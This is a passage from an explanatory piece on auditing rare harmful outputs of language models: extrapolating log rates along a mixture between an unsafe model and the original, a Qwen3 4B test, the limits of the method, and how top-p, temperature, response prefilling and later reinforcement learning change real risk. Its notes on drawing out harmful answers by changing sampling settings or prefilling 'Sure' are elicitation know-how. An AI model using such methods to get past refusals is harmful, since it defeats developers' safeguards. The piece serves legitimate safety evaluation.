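The mixture is the unsafe version at α = 0 and the original model at α = 1. The auditor measures how often the mixture gives harmful answers at values of α where they are common, then fits a straight line to the logarithm of the rate. If the rate is 10% at α = 0.6, 1% at 0.7 and 0.1% at 0.8, extending the line to α = 1 gives a predicted rate of one in 100,000 for the original model.

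In a test with Qwen3 4B, logit path extrapolation had to distinguish two groups of harmful requests, neither of which had produced a harmful answer in 100 attempts. In 100,000 attempts, the model answered the first group harmfully at least once and the second group never. The method separated the groups as well as ordinary sampling did with up to 30 times as many answers, and better than importance sampling did. This is good evidence that it can rank requests by risk, but a method can rank well even if its probabilities are all too low or too high.

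The straight line is an observed pattern and may not hold for other models. For one fixed text, the true curve always bends downwards, so a line fitted at lower values of α overestimates the text's probability. For the total probability of many harmful texts, the curve can bend either way.

The method can also miss harmful answers that the unsafe version rarely gives. Suppose the original model gives one kind of harmful answer once in a million attempts and another once in 100,000, but the unsafe version gives only the first kind. The line would give an estimate of about one in a million, although the true total is 11 in a million. Importance sampling would usually underestimate the total in the same way, because it can only weight the answers it draws.

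### Sampling settings in deployment

Most of these estimates assume that the model draws tokens at their ordinary probabilities. If a service uses a truncation rule, some of the outputs may be impossible. Suppose a model begins its response with a refusal with probability 0.97 and with "Sure" with probability 0.001. Top-p sampling at 0.95 keeps only the refusal, so the service would not output "Sure" even if training had raised its probability from one in a million to one in 1,000. An auditor can ignore that token as long as the company controls the setting and the context stays the same.

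Truncation doesn't remove harmful answers made of plausible tokens, such as the 20-token reply above. Which tokens it removes also depends on the context. If a different wording lowers the refusal's probability to 0.90 and raises that of "Sure" to 0.06, top-p keeps both, and the model outputs "Sure" about 6% of the time. The rewording results from Angell and colleagues suggest that shifts of this size can happen without any attempt at manipulation.

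Anyone who runs an open model can also turn truncation off or raise the temperature, and Angell and colleagues cite earlier work that obtained harmful answers just by searching over sampling settings. At a temperature of 2, the tail of the 100,003-token example would supply 66% of the draws instead of 0.01%. Most of those draws would be nonsense, but a harmful opening could be among them. If a service lets users write the beginning of the model's answer, they can supply "Sure" themselves, however low its probability.

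Later training can also make an improbable output matter. Reinforcement learning usually reinforces only what the model produces. In 100,000 training responses, an output with a probability of one in a billion would probably never appear, but one with a probability of one in 10,000 would appear about ten times, and a flawed reward could then make it common. A developer who plans to keep training a model, or to release its parameters, therefore has reason to look at outputs that the current sampling settings would never produce.
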